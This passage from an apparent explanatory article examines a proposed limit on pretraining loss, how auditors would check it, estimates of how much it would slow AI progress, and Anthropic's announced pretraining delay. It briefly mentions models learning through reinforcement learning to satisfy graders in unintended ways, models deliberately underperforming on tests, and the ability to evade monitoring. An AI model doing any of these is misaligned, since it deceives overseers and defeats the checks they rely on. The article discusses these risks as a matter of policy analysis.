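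An auditor would easily notice a missing Z, but could have more trouble with an unusual tokenizer or a model trained partly on a task other than predicting the next token, either of which may have a legitimate reason. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code, inspect the data and train the model further to bring out abilities the company might have hidden. Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

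### How much a loss limit would slow progress

OpenAI's models suggest that a loss limit could miss a great deal. If OpenAI had accepted a limit of 0.90 nats in 2023, it could still have released GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Of the four models in the table, the limit would have stopped only GPT-4.5, which scored lower than both reasoning models.

Ivanov tried to estimate the general effect from the 19 open-weight models, which had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base loss and release date. For a given base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace remained with loss held fixed (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the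 leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

It may not carry over. Developers of open models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, which raises their scores without changing the base loss. That source of improvement would grow more slowly if the closed models were also under a limit. On the other hand, the leading companies would have a much stronger incentive to work on reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining. Ord argues that each further gain from reinforcement learning needs far more compute, which suggests that this approach would eventually become expensive, but not that companies with budgets in the tens of billions couldn't afford it.

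Kaplan's main objection to a loss limit is that limiting pretraining could push companies towards reinforcement learning, the part of training where it is hardest to be sure what a model has learned. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the result it achieves, so the model can learn to satisfy the grader in ways its developers didn't intend. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still better systems despite the limit.

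Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Someone might then steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended. If the backlog explanation for OpenAI's 2026 curve is correct, the curve shows how quickly loss can fall when a company does this. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

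They still support the proposal, though they prefer others. A temporary delay has value even if faster progress follows, and companies could improve a weak standard later. The argument depends on the companies treating a loss limit as a first step. If they treated it as sufficient and put their effort into reinforcement learning, Kaplan's objection would be much stronger.

Kaplan proposes tracking several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep working with outside auditors, according to oaoage. Capability scores would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but tests become less informative as models approach full marks, and a model can deliberately do badly on one. Kaplan's and Pachocki's proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange,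 since Pachocki also wanted limits to include "other measurements".

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, without waiting for an agreement, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

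Anthropic gave up something of commercial value by delaying the run during a close race, without a promise that rivals would do the same. The delay's direct effect is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six-week postponement. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the January run can start with a better recipe than a November run could have.
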